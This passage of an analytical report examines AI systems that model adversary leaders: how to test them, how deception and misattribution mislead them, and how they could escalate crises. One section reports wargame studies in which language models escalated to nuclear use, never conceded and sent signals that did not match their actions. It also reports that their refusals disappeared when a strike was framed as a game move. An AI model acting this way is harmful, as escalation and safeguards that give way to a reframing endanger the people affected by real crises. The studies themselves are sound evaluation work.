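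To get enough outcomes, the agency could have the software forecast a leader's smaller decisions, such as whether he will attend a summit, dismiss a minister or extend a military exercise. A few hundred of these forecasts would show whether the profile predicts anything. If the software fails at them, it deserves little trust in forecasting a decision to go to war, though success would not prove that it can predict one.

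Past crises are quicker to use, but the model must not know how they ended. Telling it to ignore the outcome does not work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that models instructed to ignore what they knew kept an advantage on old questions, even when their written reasoning seemed free of later knowledge. Search tools can also leak later information, and models sometimes know about events after their official training cutoff. The wording of a question may also give the answer away, since asking in which month a ruler will invade reveals that he did. Crises that begin after training are the safest choice, as in the study of the Iran war. A developer could also train a model only on text from before a crisis, but that is expensive and would produce a weaker model than the one in use.

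Whatever the test, the score means little without something simple to compare it with. The obvious baselines are a forecast that nothing will change, the base rate, a prediction market's price and an experienced analyst working without the software. Testers can express the comparison as skill:

skill = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

Against the base rate, the Canadian analysts had a skill of 69 per cent (1 − 0.074 ÷ 0.240), while the attack-warning system had 13 per cent. The most useful baseline for a leader model is the same software with the psychological profile removed. If the forecasts are just as good without the profile, it adds nothing to their accuracy, however insightful it seems. This test requires few resources and no secret data from the adversary, but no results for a real head of state appear to have been published.

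None of these tests would show that a recommended pressure works, because the system's forecasts for the options that officials reject are not scored. For low-stakes matters, such as the wording or timing of a diplomatic message, officials could choose at random between options they thought equally good and compare the results. In the earlier example, sanctions had a 33 per cent chance of success and the offer had a 43 per cent chance. Officials would need about 370 trials of each to have a good chance of detecting this difference, far more than any government will have with one leader.

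## Deception and misattribution

A system that predicts a leader well may fail once he knows about it, because he can change the evidence it collects. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) defines deception as deliberately misleading a foe so that the foe's actions serve one's own goals. A leader attempting this would try to make the system produce a particular forecast that leads its users to a particular decision.

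An adversary leader can sound conciliatory in public while preparing an attack, or move troops mainly so that satellites will see them. His intelligence services can plant documents, forge recordings and videos, or put false stories on websites that software collects. Misleading speeches distort his psychological profile, while staged troop movements distort the forecast even if the profile is right. False stories can do both, and they can reach a persona simulation through its training text or the documents it looks up. The scoring rules for operational codes and leadership traits are public, so a leader's staff could deliberately shift his scores.

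Armies at war routinely send fake signals. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025, knowing that Russian forces were listening.

A leader who stages evidence can make an otherwise informative intercept almost useless. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and then intercept an order to prepare one. A leader who means to attack would produce such an intercept with probability 0.6, and a leader who is bluffing would do so with probability 0.06. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack rises to 71 per cent. But if a bluffing leader knows who is listening and stages the order half the time, he produces the intercept with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53, and the chance of an attack is only 22 per cent. Software trained on years without staging would still use 0.06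 and report 71 per cent, because the intercept is identical in both cases.

Forged recordings of public statements are easier to expose than forged recordings of private conversations. In March 2022 a fake video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. He replied with his own video the same day, and few people seem to have believed the fake. But an agency that thinks it has intercepted a hostile president's phone call is unlikely to be able to confirm with him that the voice is his.

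### Reflexive control

Since the 1960s, Soviet and Russian theorists have studied how to lead an opponent to a chosen decision, which they call reflexive control. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, defines it as conveying specially prepared information to an opponent "to incline him to voluntarily make the predetermined decision". The NATO Defense College's *Russia's Renewed Military* defines it similarly and also stresses that the opponent acts voluntarily. Reflexive control differs from ordinary concealment, such as hiding a tank, because the planner starts from the decision he wants the enemy to make and works back to what the enemy would have to believe.

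The controlling side therefore studies what Colonel S. Leonenko, one of the Russian theorists whom Thomas discusses, called the opponent's "filter", the concepts, knowledge and experience that a commander uses to separate true information from false. The filter includes a psychological portrait of the commander, and the main task is to find its weak link. This is much like looking for a pressure point, except that the target may be the government doing the profiling. Thomas adds that the filter now includes computers as well as people. A government's model of an adversary is part of its own filter, and an opponent who learns how the model weighs evidence also learns which evidence to supply.

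Leonenko measured how far each side reasons about the other in "degrees of reflex". A side that ignores its opponent's behaviour has degree 0. A side that models its opponent, but assumes the opponent is not modelling it in return, has degree 1. A side that recognises its opponent has degree 1, and allows for that, has degree 2. A program that predicts a leader from his record has degree 1, and a leader who stages evidence for that program has degree 2. In the theory, the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning. But a government that overestimates its opponent's degree will see tricks in honest moves, so adding degrees to the software does not always improve it.

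Thomas illustrates the theorists' idea with a deception from the Cold War. The Soviet Union paraded fake intercontinental missiles, knowing that foreign attachés would report them, and prepared supporting evidence for intelligence services to find when they investigated. The aim was to lead Western scientists into fruitless research.

The other example is from October 1993, when opponents of President Boris Yeltsin occupied the Russian parliament building. The security services let protesters overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation of two officers discussing storming the parliament. One officer said repeatedly that they must get "the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and another leader came out and told the crowd to seize a television station, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them.

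Thomas heard this story from a lieutenant in the interior ministry, and nobody knows whether Khasbulatov would have done the same without the broadcast. The missile example includes the Soviet aim but no measure of how much time Western scientists lost. Thomas also reports that some Russians regard the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s as reflexive control that exhausted the Soviet economy. Almost any costly decision can look like the result of a plot afterwards, so these stories are much better evidence that Russian officers take the idea seriously than that it reliably works.

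"Pacification", a technique listed by Colonel S. A. Komov, is a particular problem for software that learns from outcomes. It means persuading the enemy that preparations for an attack are only planned training. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, puts the chance that the next build-up ends in an attack at (attacks + 1) ÷ (build-ups + 2). After eight build-ups without an attack, the estimate is 10 per cent, whether the adversary was really training or was repeating the exercise to lower the estimate.

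### Why automated collection is exposed

Leonenko thought computers could make reflexive control harder, because fast, accurate processing can reveal an inconsistency that a tired analyst would miss. But he thought they could also make it easier, because they lack human intuition, and he worried about machines that cannot assess what is happening around them. Thomas cites Kosovo, where Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors and NATO fired at fake targets.

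Speed also leaves less time for checking. An American intelligence official quoted in Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* described a picture for operators that combines dozens of data sources, perhaps thousands, and updates every 15 minutes. Finding out who first posted a document can take more than a day, and the picture would update 96 times in that day. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, warns that AI brings fabricated outputs and opaque decision processes, while stress and compressed timelines make people's judgement less reliable. One of the Russian methods is to shorten the enemy's decision time, and another is to overload him with conflicting information. A system that must react at once makes the first method easier for the adversary, though automation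 should cope with the volume of information better than people do.

In a speech in Honolulu in August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads U.S. Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to the Defense One article. He said this would affect military operations and the country's ability to "generate that unity of effort" to deter or defend against an attack. His own staff had made deepfakes that outsiders probably could not have recognised. According to the headline, he thinks such deception raises the chances of a large conflict. His remarks in the article are narrower, although weaker deterrence could certainly have that result.

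Bradley's warning applies both to believing a forgery and to dismissing something genuine. An unnamed counter-intelligence official told Defense One that every source will become "increasingly suspect", and that forgers can now fool the people who best know the person being impersonated. Bradley also expects AI agents to attack the government's own data, which would change the content of a genuine source.

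### Wrong actor, wrong level, wrong motive

Misattribution can happen with or without deception. It takes three forms:

- wrong actor: analysts blame one state or group for what another did;
- wrong level: they take a subordinate's act for the leader's decision;
- wrong motive: they identify the person who decided but misunderstand why.

Cyberattacks provide clear examples of misattribution. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. A model of North Korea's leader that treated the attack as his would have become less accurate by including it. Garcia and Giordano argue in *Irregular Warfare Part Two* that irregular warfare has always exploited uncertainty about who is responsible, and that AI lets attackers do so on a much larger scale.

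The best-known case of attributing an act to the wrong level of command occurred on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. President John F. Kennedy had just received two letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and asked his advisers how the shootdown fitted with the letters. Defence secretary Robert McNamara did not know. Kennedy called the shootdown an escalation "by them". One official reasoned that undisciplined Cuban gunners might open fire, but that a Russian missile crew would not do so by accident.

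That official was right that the shootdown was deliberate, but Khrushchev had not ordered it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dragon Lady Down* (2021), the historian Serhii Plokhy reconstructs what happened. General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, had forbidden his troops to fire on American planes without his direct order. He had kidney disease and had gone to rest after a sleepless night. His deputies, Stepan Grechko and Leonid Garbuz, could not reach him while the U-2 spent more than an hour photographing Soviet positions. Grechko decided to shoot the plane down and told Garbuz, "I guess we'll both answer for it."

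The next day, the Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky, told Pliev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging (Malinovsky, 1962, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). Two and a half hours later, Malinovsky sent a second telegram forbidding Pliev to send up fighters, in addition to an order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles. In his report to Khrushchev, however, Malinovsky said only that the troops had fired to keep the photographs out of American hands, without naming who gave the order. Even if the Americans had intercepted this report, they would probably have concluded that the shootdown was official policy.

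Khrushchev was alarmed that a subordinate had ordered the attack, and Plokhy argues that this fear of losing control helped persuade him to settle. A model whose output showed Khrushchev hardening his position after the shootdown would therefore have been wrong, because he was moving towards a settlement. JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962) records that Kennedy was ready to bomb the missile sites if Cuba's defences fired again the next day. In another JFK Library record, Llewellyn Thompson, an adviser on the Soviet Union, warned that nobody could draw conclusions from shots at an American plane.

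### Saddam Hussein's weapons

The United States misread Saddam Hussein's motives before it invaded Iraq in 2003. Iraq had obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and American officials concluded that it was hiding chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes. Investigators later found no credible evidence for the American claims. Iraq had destroyed some of its old stocks without UN supervision, so it could not easily prove that they were gone. Saddam later acknowledged that destroying them unsupervised was a mistake.

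Saddam gave his own explanation to the FBI agent George Piro, who led 20 formal interviews and at least five conversations with him in 2004 (Battle 2009, *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*). Piro's notes from June, quoted in History News Network's *FBI says Saddam's weapons bluff aimed at Iran*, record Saddam's belief that Iraq "could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran". The FBI concludes that Saddam misled the world about his weapons because he feared another war with Iran, though he intended to rebuild them.

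The interviews are weaker evidence for this popular explanation than they seem. Piro let Saddam believe he was talking to a senior official who reported directly to the president, so Saddam may have been trying to influence Washington. *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), a blog post by emptywheel, argues that the interrogators led him towards the answer they wanted. The bluff explanation also has to account for Iraq's official denials that it had the weapons.

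In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) gives a different account, in which further revelations about Iraq's past weapons made the UN unlikely to lift its sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders also had pervasive "principal-agent" problems, meaning they could not be sure that subordinates carried out orders or reported honestly. In a talk on the same research, Braut-Hegghammer described disagreements inside the Iraqi state about what to disclose and what to deny.

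Saddam Hussein's obstruction of weapons inspections was consistent with three motives, each calling for a different response. If he was protecting hidden weapons, a stronger threat might have made him give them up. If he feared Iran, he might have accepted a way to prove disarmament privately. If he thought honesty would bring no relief, he needed a credible assurance that it would. An analyst who counted each new incident as proof of hidden weapons would have become more confident without any evidence that ruled out the other two motives.

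In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between misreading a state's motives and misreading the situation it faces. Either mistake can produce a wrong forecast, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which one was made. Officials who get an unwelcome surprise usually think they misread the motives. According to Braut-Hegghammer, American officials also misunderstood Iraq's situation, a mistake that a better profile of Saddam would not have corrected.

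### One leader by design

Long before they had software, governments tended to see too much of an adversary's behaviour as part of a single plan. Jervis proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that actors see the behaviour of others as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is, because they know about the bargaining and confusion in their own government but see only the results of another's. In the late 1880s, for instance, German and American agents in Samoa provoked each other while Berlin and Washington were trying to settle their dispute. Each capital tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy.

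Jervis offered this as a hypothesis and supported it with historical cases, which do not show how often governments make the mistake. Some regimes do depend heavily on one person. Emptywheel quotes an insider's account of the weapons search in Iraq: "What counted was what Saddam thought." Even in Iraq, Braut-Hegghammer found that officials disagreed about what to reveal.

A system built around one leader assumes that every action it records was that leader's choice. The noisy-choice formula has no term for decisions made by anyone else, such as a general who acts while the leader is asleep. If the software records the general's action as the leader's, it can account for the action only by changing its estimate of the leader.

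Invented numbers for the Cuban case show how much misattribution matters. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that Khrushchev has hardened his position and a 70 per cent chance that he wants a settlement. He would order a shootdown with a probability of 50 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second. If the analysts assume that only he can give the order, a shootdown should raise their estimate of the chance that he has hardened his position from 30 to 81 per cent. If they also allow a 20 per cent chance that local officers would fire without permission, the probability of a shootdown becomes 60 per cent in the first case and 24 per cent in the second, and their estimate should rise only to 52 per cent.

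Mason Moore's article in the Irregular Warfare Center's *PRISM* (2026) argues, according to the editor's summary, that America's main adversaries have centralised command structures for influencing opinion. In the same issue, Eginhards Volāns describes Russia's armed, cyber and influence proxies as an informal, layered and competitive system, neither wholly centralised nor wholly improvised. Both could be right, since a government can control its broadcasters more tightly than its proxies. But an adversary model that represents "Russia" as Putin would treat a broadcast and a proxy's sabotage as equally good evidence of his intentions.

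### Defences and their limits

The most basic defence is to check a source before using it in the model. Analysts can ask where a file first appeared, who had access to it, whether its technical details fit its supposed origin and who would gain if the analysts believed it. They can also rerun the forecast with each source removed in turn. If removing one intercept cuts the estimated risk of attack from 71 to 20 per cent, a person should check that intercept before anyone acts. Digital signatures can help authenticate a government's own announcements, but a hostile leader's private calls carry no signature. Software that detects forgeries also cannot detect a lie in a genuine document.

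Independent channels help because a deceiver has to corrupt several at once. Suppose the initial chance of an attack is 20 per cent, and three reports are each three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if one is not. If the reports are independent, together they raise the chance to 87 per cent. If all three repeat one original report, they count only once and raise it to 43 per cent. Software that collects thousands of web pages can easily count copies as independent confirmation.

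Channels that look independent may carry false information from the same deceiver. The Soviet missile parades, for example, were meant to show Western intelligence services a false picture from several directions. An honest source can mislead too. According to Jervis, Germany and Japan sometimes misinformed their own ambassadors so that they would deceive foreign governments more convincingly. Such an ambassador would pass any test of sincerity. False information can also come from someone other than the adversary. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, one of the most damaging sources on Iraq, invented his story about mobile weapons laboratories.

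Analysts can also write down rival explanations and look for evidence that would distinguish them. In April 1940 Britain and Norway detected German ships heading north and took this as confirmation that the ships would try to break into the Atlantic. Germany was actually invading Norway, and the early part of the route was the same for both plans. Jervis thought the interpretation was reasonable but that officials should have been less confident in it. A model of a leader could list competing explanations with a likelihood for each, as DARPA planned for RAID. The list should include deception, along with an estimate of how difficult the deception would be. Without that estimate, deception can explain away any evidence, including a sincere offer of peace.

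The natural way to avoid attributing a subordinate's act to the leader is to model factions and organisations as well. The model would need to cover who can give an order, who might disobey and who reports to whom. This requires much more information about people who rarely speak in public. In 1962 it would have required knowing about Pliev's orders and his illness, which Washington had little hope of learning within hours. A simpler approach is to reserve some probability for unauthorised acts, as in the calculation about Khrushchev, but there are few historical cases from which to estimate it. Setting that probability high also makes deception easier, because a leader who learns of it can order an attack and blame a subordinate.

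## How modelling a leader can escalate a crisis

Deception and misattribution can make a forecast wrong, but a forecast makes a crisis worse only when somebody acts on it. Even a fairly accurate model can contribute to escalation, because it may encourage a government to make a threat it would otherwise have avoided, or may change how the adversary behaves.

### Routes to escalation

A government may issue a threat because its software overestimates the chance that it will work. Suppose a concession is worth 10 to the government and a refused threat leaves it 15 worse off, since it must then back down in public or fight. The threat is worth making only if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of working. If the software's estimate is 80 per cent, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5. If the true chance is 40 per cent, which is close to the base rate in Sechser's data, the government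 should expect to lose 5.

Searching for the best pressure point makes such overestimates more likely. Suppose the software compares 20 threats that each have a 40 per cent chance of working, and its estimates typically miss by about 10 percentage points (one standard deviation). The top-ranked threat will appear, on average, to have a 59 per cent chance, because its estimate had the largest upward error. An agency can correct for this by moving the top estimate back towards the base rate, but only if it knows how large the errors usually are. A weaker reason for concern is the prediction by Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, that AI will make leaders overconfident in nuclear crises too, for example about how vulnerable an enemy is to a first strike.

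Pressure can also make giving in worse for the leader. In the earlier example of coercion, conceding meant a loss of 50 and avoiding the threat was worth 70, so the leader conceded. If the government makes the same threat in public and the humiliation adds 30, the loss from conceding rises to 80 and the leader refuses. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* makes this point about Nikita Khrushchev, whose prestige was at stake in any public demand to remove the missiles, though less in a blockade than in an air strike. This problem is hard to avoid because a pressure point is by definition something that matters to the leader. Threatening a leader's survival is riskier still, because someone who expects to lose power or be killed anyway has little reason to hold back.

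Faster decisions leave less time to notice mistakes. In 1983 the Soviet Union calculated that new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany would cut its warning of an attack on Moscow to about eight minutes, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Soviets had overestimated the range of the missiles, which could not reach Moscow from there. Software that models leaders could speed up diplomacy if officials receive a forecast and a suggested reply within minutes and assume that the other side is doing the same. In 1962 Kennedy held off retaliating after a U-2 spy plane was shot down over Cuba, and by the next day Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles there. Faster analysis could also give officials more time to think, if they used it that way.

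A leader who learns that a foreign government is profiling him may stop giving interviews, confine decisions to a few confidants or behave erratically on purpose. There seems to be no well-documented public case of this, and the nearest evidence concerns secrecy in general. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the Soviet Union hid many of its military preparations during a NATO exercise in 1983. The Soviets might have been preparing to strike first, or they might have wanted to be able to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. These look much the same from outside, so a leader who becomes secretive out of fear can alarm the other side.

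When both governments use such systems, each system takes the other side's precautions as data. Suppose each side sets its alert level at 10 plus a fraction *k* of the other's level the day before. If *k* is below 1, both levels settle at 10 ÷ (1 − *k*), which is 20 if *k* is 0.5 and 100 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, they rise without limit. Lewis Fry Richardson used similar equations to describe arms races. Alert levels can rise this way even when each system correctly predicts that the other side will raise its alert, so both systems could score well on accuracy while making war more likely.

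CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also warns that a state trying to defeat an adversary's algorithms might blind the adversary and trigger an automatic nuclear response. But CSIS thinks the balance of AI capabilities is unlikely to change how risky escalation appears.

### RYaN

The closest historical precedent for a computer that warns of an adversary's decision to attack is the Soviet programme RYaN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". According to the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), the KGB developed a computer model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979, after telling Soviet leaders that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without one.

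The model gave the combined military, economic and political power of the United States a fixed value of 100 and scored the Soviet Union on the same scale, using 40,000 weighted pieces of data. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. They considered it dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45. A further fall of 11 per cent would have brought it to about 40, and an error of that size could easily go unnoticed among 40,000 weights.

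RYaN relied on one assumption about American leaders, that they might launch a surprise attack if their country became strong enough. It did not model Ronald Reagan or any other individual, so a president who had no wish to attack would have looked as dangerous as one who did. The model's factors reportedly came from what the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War, which for them began with a surprise German invasion.

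Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and PFIAB suspected that a numerical answer appealed to them. Monthly reports went to the Politburo, the country's main decision-making body. But PFIAB found no evidence that the Politburo had made military plans based on the score.

From 1981 the KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. East Germany's foreign intelligence service joined the effort, which lasted until 1989, as Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Officers monitored military bases, banks, slaughterhouses and the movement of rare paintings. From February 1983 offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. Most officers in London doubted an attack was coming, but they sent what Moscow wanted. One report described a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised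 it as especially interesting.

PFIAB called this a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried. Automated collection could repeat the mistake much faster. For example, a blood drive is about as likely in peacetime as before a war, so a report of one should barely change the estimated chance of an attack. If software wrongly treated each such report as 10 per cent more likely when an attack is coming, fifty reports would multiply its estimated odds of an attack by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, raising the estimated chance from 0.1 per cent to more than 10 per cent.

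### Able Archer 83

Relations between NATO and the Soviet Union were very poor by the autumn of 1983. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the Pershing II missiles were about to arrive. From 7 to 11 November NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year NATO tested new procedures and simulated moving its forces from normal readiness to a general alert.

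The Soviet armed forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. PFIAB reports that they flew more than 36 intelligence flights, halted other flying for a week and moved nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them. Some aircraft were ready to take off within 30 minutes. Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the alert and instructed American forces not to raise their own readiness. This kept the two sides from reacting to each other's alerts. PFIAB thought the officers had been right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what such an alert might mean.

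Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Nate Jones and several others argue that Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published Soviet documents showing that concern about war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. PFIAB was more cautious about the exercise itself, concluding that Soviet commanders "may have been seriously concerned" but that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge. It also noted that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war.

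*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that there was no near miss. Miles found no sign in the archives of former Soviet allies that leaders thought the exercise hid a surprise attack, or that they considered striking first. Russian memoirs of the period do not mention it either. Most of the case for a near miss comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, and even he later said the exercise was "not a cause of urgent concern".

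Miles also describes RYaN as a research project years from being usable. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about it had not yet been made. The list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. This is hard to reconcile with PFIAB's account of a model that was running in 1979, though the two accounts may describe different parts of the programme.

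Miles has the better case on the main question. The Soviet alert is well supported, because the evidence for it does not depend on Gordievsky's memory, but there is little evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a nuclear strike. Leaders can fear war in general without believing that a particular exercise is the start of one. The KGB's archives remain mostly closed, however, so new documents could still change this conclusion.

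PFIAB's criticism of American analysts holds whether or not Soviet leaders really feared an imminent conflict. In 1984 the analysts told the president they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of one. PFIAB thought they should have given numerical estimates of each plausible explanation's probability and the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts put the chance that the fear is real at 20 per cent, the harm from wrongly dismissing it at 100, and the harm from needlessly reassuring the Soviets at 5. The expected harm from dismissing the fear is 0.2 × 100 = 20, and that from offering reassurance is 0.8 × 5 = 4. Reassurance is the better choice even though the fear is probably not real. If a leader model reports only the most likely explanation, its users won't have the figures to make this comparison.

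### Understanding an adversary can prevent war

The same episode also supports the case for profiling, because knowing what an adversary fears can help a government see which of its own actions to avoid. Gordievsky told the British that Soviet officials were afraid, and the British told the Americans. Slate (2021) reports that the CIA's top officials dismissed this as propaganda for more than a year, but judges that the scare had good consequences. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention.

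The best example is Llewellyn Thompson, who was the American ambassador in Moscow until a few months before the Cuban missile crisis and knew Khrushchev personally. *Embassy Moscow* (2013) quotes an account in which Kennedy's advisers questioned Thompson closely about Khrushchev's motives, state of mind and vulnerability to a coup, and about how Khrushchev would respond to each American action. An adversary model is supposed to answer much the same questions.

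Thompson mainly used his knowledge of Khrushchev to look for a way out of the crisis. On 18 October 1962 he advised Kennedy to "make it as easy as possible for him to back down", as the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported from the White House recordings. The National Security Archive (2018) also credits Thompson with moving the discussion from an air strike towards a naval quarantine, which would give Khrushchev a chance to stop.

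On 27 October Kennedy had two letters from Khrushchev. In the first, which was private, Khrushchev vaguely offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In the second, which was public, he also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev would still accept the first deal. Thompson thought he would, because Khrushchev could tell his people that he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy based his reply on the terms of the first letter, and Khrushchev accepted the next day.

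Thompson's advice was not the only reason the crisis ended. History News Network recounts that several people have received credit for the idea of answering the first letter. Kennedy also privately gave a hedged promise to withdraw the missiles from Turkey, according to Bernstein in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, so he did not simply ignore the second letter. Thompson may have misjudged why Khrushchev sent the missiles. He thought the main purpose was a showdown over Berlin, as a review for H-Diplo notes, and historians still debate this. But advice is safer when it works under several explanations, and Thompson's did, since Khrushchev needed a dignified way to retreat in any case.

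Kallisti's stated aim of preventing unwanted escalation is reasonable, and a system that could do some of what Thompson did would be valuable. But DARPA's original solicitation also named compellence, and the two aims can conflict. Suppose a threat has a 50 per cent chance of winning a concession and a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, while an offer has a 40 per cent chance of winning the concession and a 1 per cent chance of starting a war. Software that ranks options by the chance of a concession will recommend the threat. DARPA has not said publicly how Kallisti should weigh the two aims.

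### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play governments in invented crises to test whether the models escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two early studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and that the models' choices depended heavily on how the scenario was framed. The models also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents, which a leader model must do above all. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

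Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and then simultaneously chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, scored at −95, to all-out nuclear war, scored at 1,000. Payne gave the models descriptions of the actions but not their scores. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the move was told it was an accident.

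The results were alarming by historical standards:

- In 95 per cent of games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of fighting. In 76 per cent at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack.
- All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The accident rule caused the other two, after GPT-5.2 had chosen steps that were extreme but less than all-out war.
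- No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing.
- After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between scenarios. In games with no deadline it was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline it won six of eight, and the median of its highest escalation scores rose from 175 to 900. The win rates alone are weak evidence, because chance would split six wins across the twelve games this unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 6 per cent of the time. The change in escalation is more convincing, though Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

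The other models had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2, and this misled them. In one game, Claude was far ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted an earlier threat that GPT-5.2 had not carried out as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini's assessment mentioned that repeated bluffs might hide a real strike, but still predicted a milder action than the one that followed. The models' forecasts had often been good before this. A profile based on a leader's calm behaviour can fail in the same way when the leader is about to lose.

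Later work adds to the evidence that framing matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in different languages, in a game where only one of two countries has nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An agency therefore cannot rely on a model's refusals, because a planner could remove them by accident by calling the problem a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to proliferation and arms control.

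The models' lack of concessions is probably the most useful finding for anyone who takes advice from them. A planner who asks a model for options may get only a list of larger and smaller threats, and should ask separately for concessions to offer the other side. A model that seems restrained in one test may recommend something extreme when the prompt includes a deadline, so an agency should test it with and without one. Advice also varies between models. Claude never chose all-out war, but it made strategic nuclear threats in 64 per cent of its games, compared with 29 per cent for Gemini.

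These results don't measure how real governments behave. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial, and the scenarios gave the models reasons to be aggressive. Every game had a winner, and some prompts included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. In the game with nine models, a country that launches its weapons destroys its opponent and wins without facing retaliation. Real leaders have families, generals, allies and voters, and they know they might die. Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot show whether people given the same instructions would have been more careful.

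The models were also playing leaders who wanted to win, which is a different task from advising a leader. In Solopova and colleagues' study, models that acted as analysts mostly gave cooperative reasons for their choices. To find out whether a model's advice makes a crisis more dangerous, researchers would need to give that advice to some teams of experienced officials and not to others, and compare how far each group escalates.

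## How analysts and commanders use the output

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how officials use AI models of adversary leaders. But researchers have tested how soldiers, cadets and civilians use AI advice on simpler tasks, and the results give some idea of how officials might treat a leader model. Officials are unlikely to see the model's output directly, because analysts, briefers and perhaps another program will have rewritten it first.

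### From the analyst to the minister

Suppose an analyst uses software to profile a leader who has massed troops on a border. In this invented example, the assessment changes on its way to a minister:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Analyst's assessment | There is a 70 per cent chance that he fears looking weak to his generals. If he does, a private warning has a 60 per cent chance of making him withdraw. If he does not, it has a 20 per cent chance. One of our three analysts thinks he has already decided to invade. Evidence up to March. |
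| AI summary | He probably fears looking weak to his generals, in which case a private warning has a 60 per cent chance of making him withdraw. One analyst disagrees. |
| Briefing | A private warning is likely to make him withdraw, because he fears looking weak to his generals. |
| What the minister remembers | A private warning will work. |

Each version shortens the one before fairly reasonably. But because the briefer dropped an "if", the minister approves a warning that is more likely to fail than succeed. The analyst's figures put its overall chance of success at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. The minister also never hears about the dissenting analyst, or that the leader may have replaced his generals since March.

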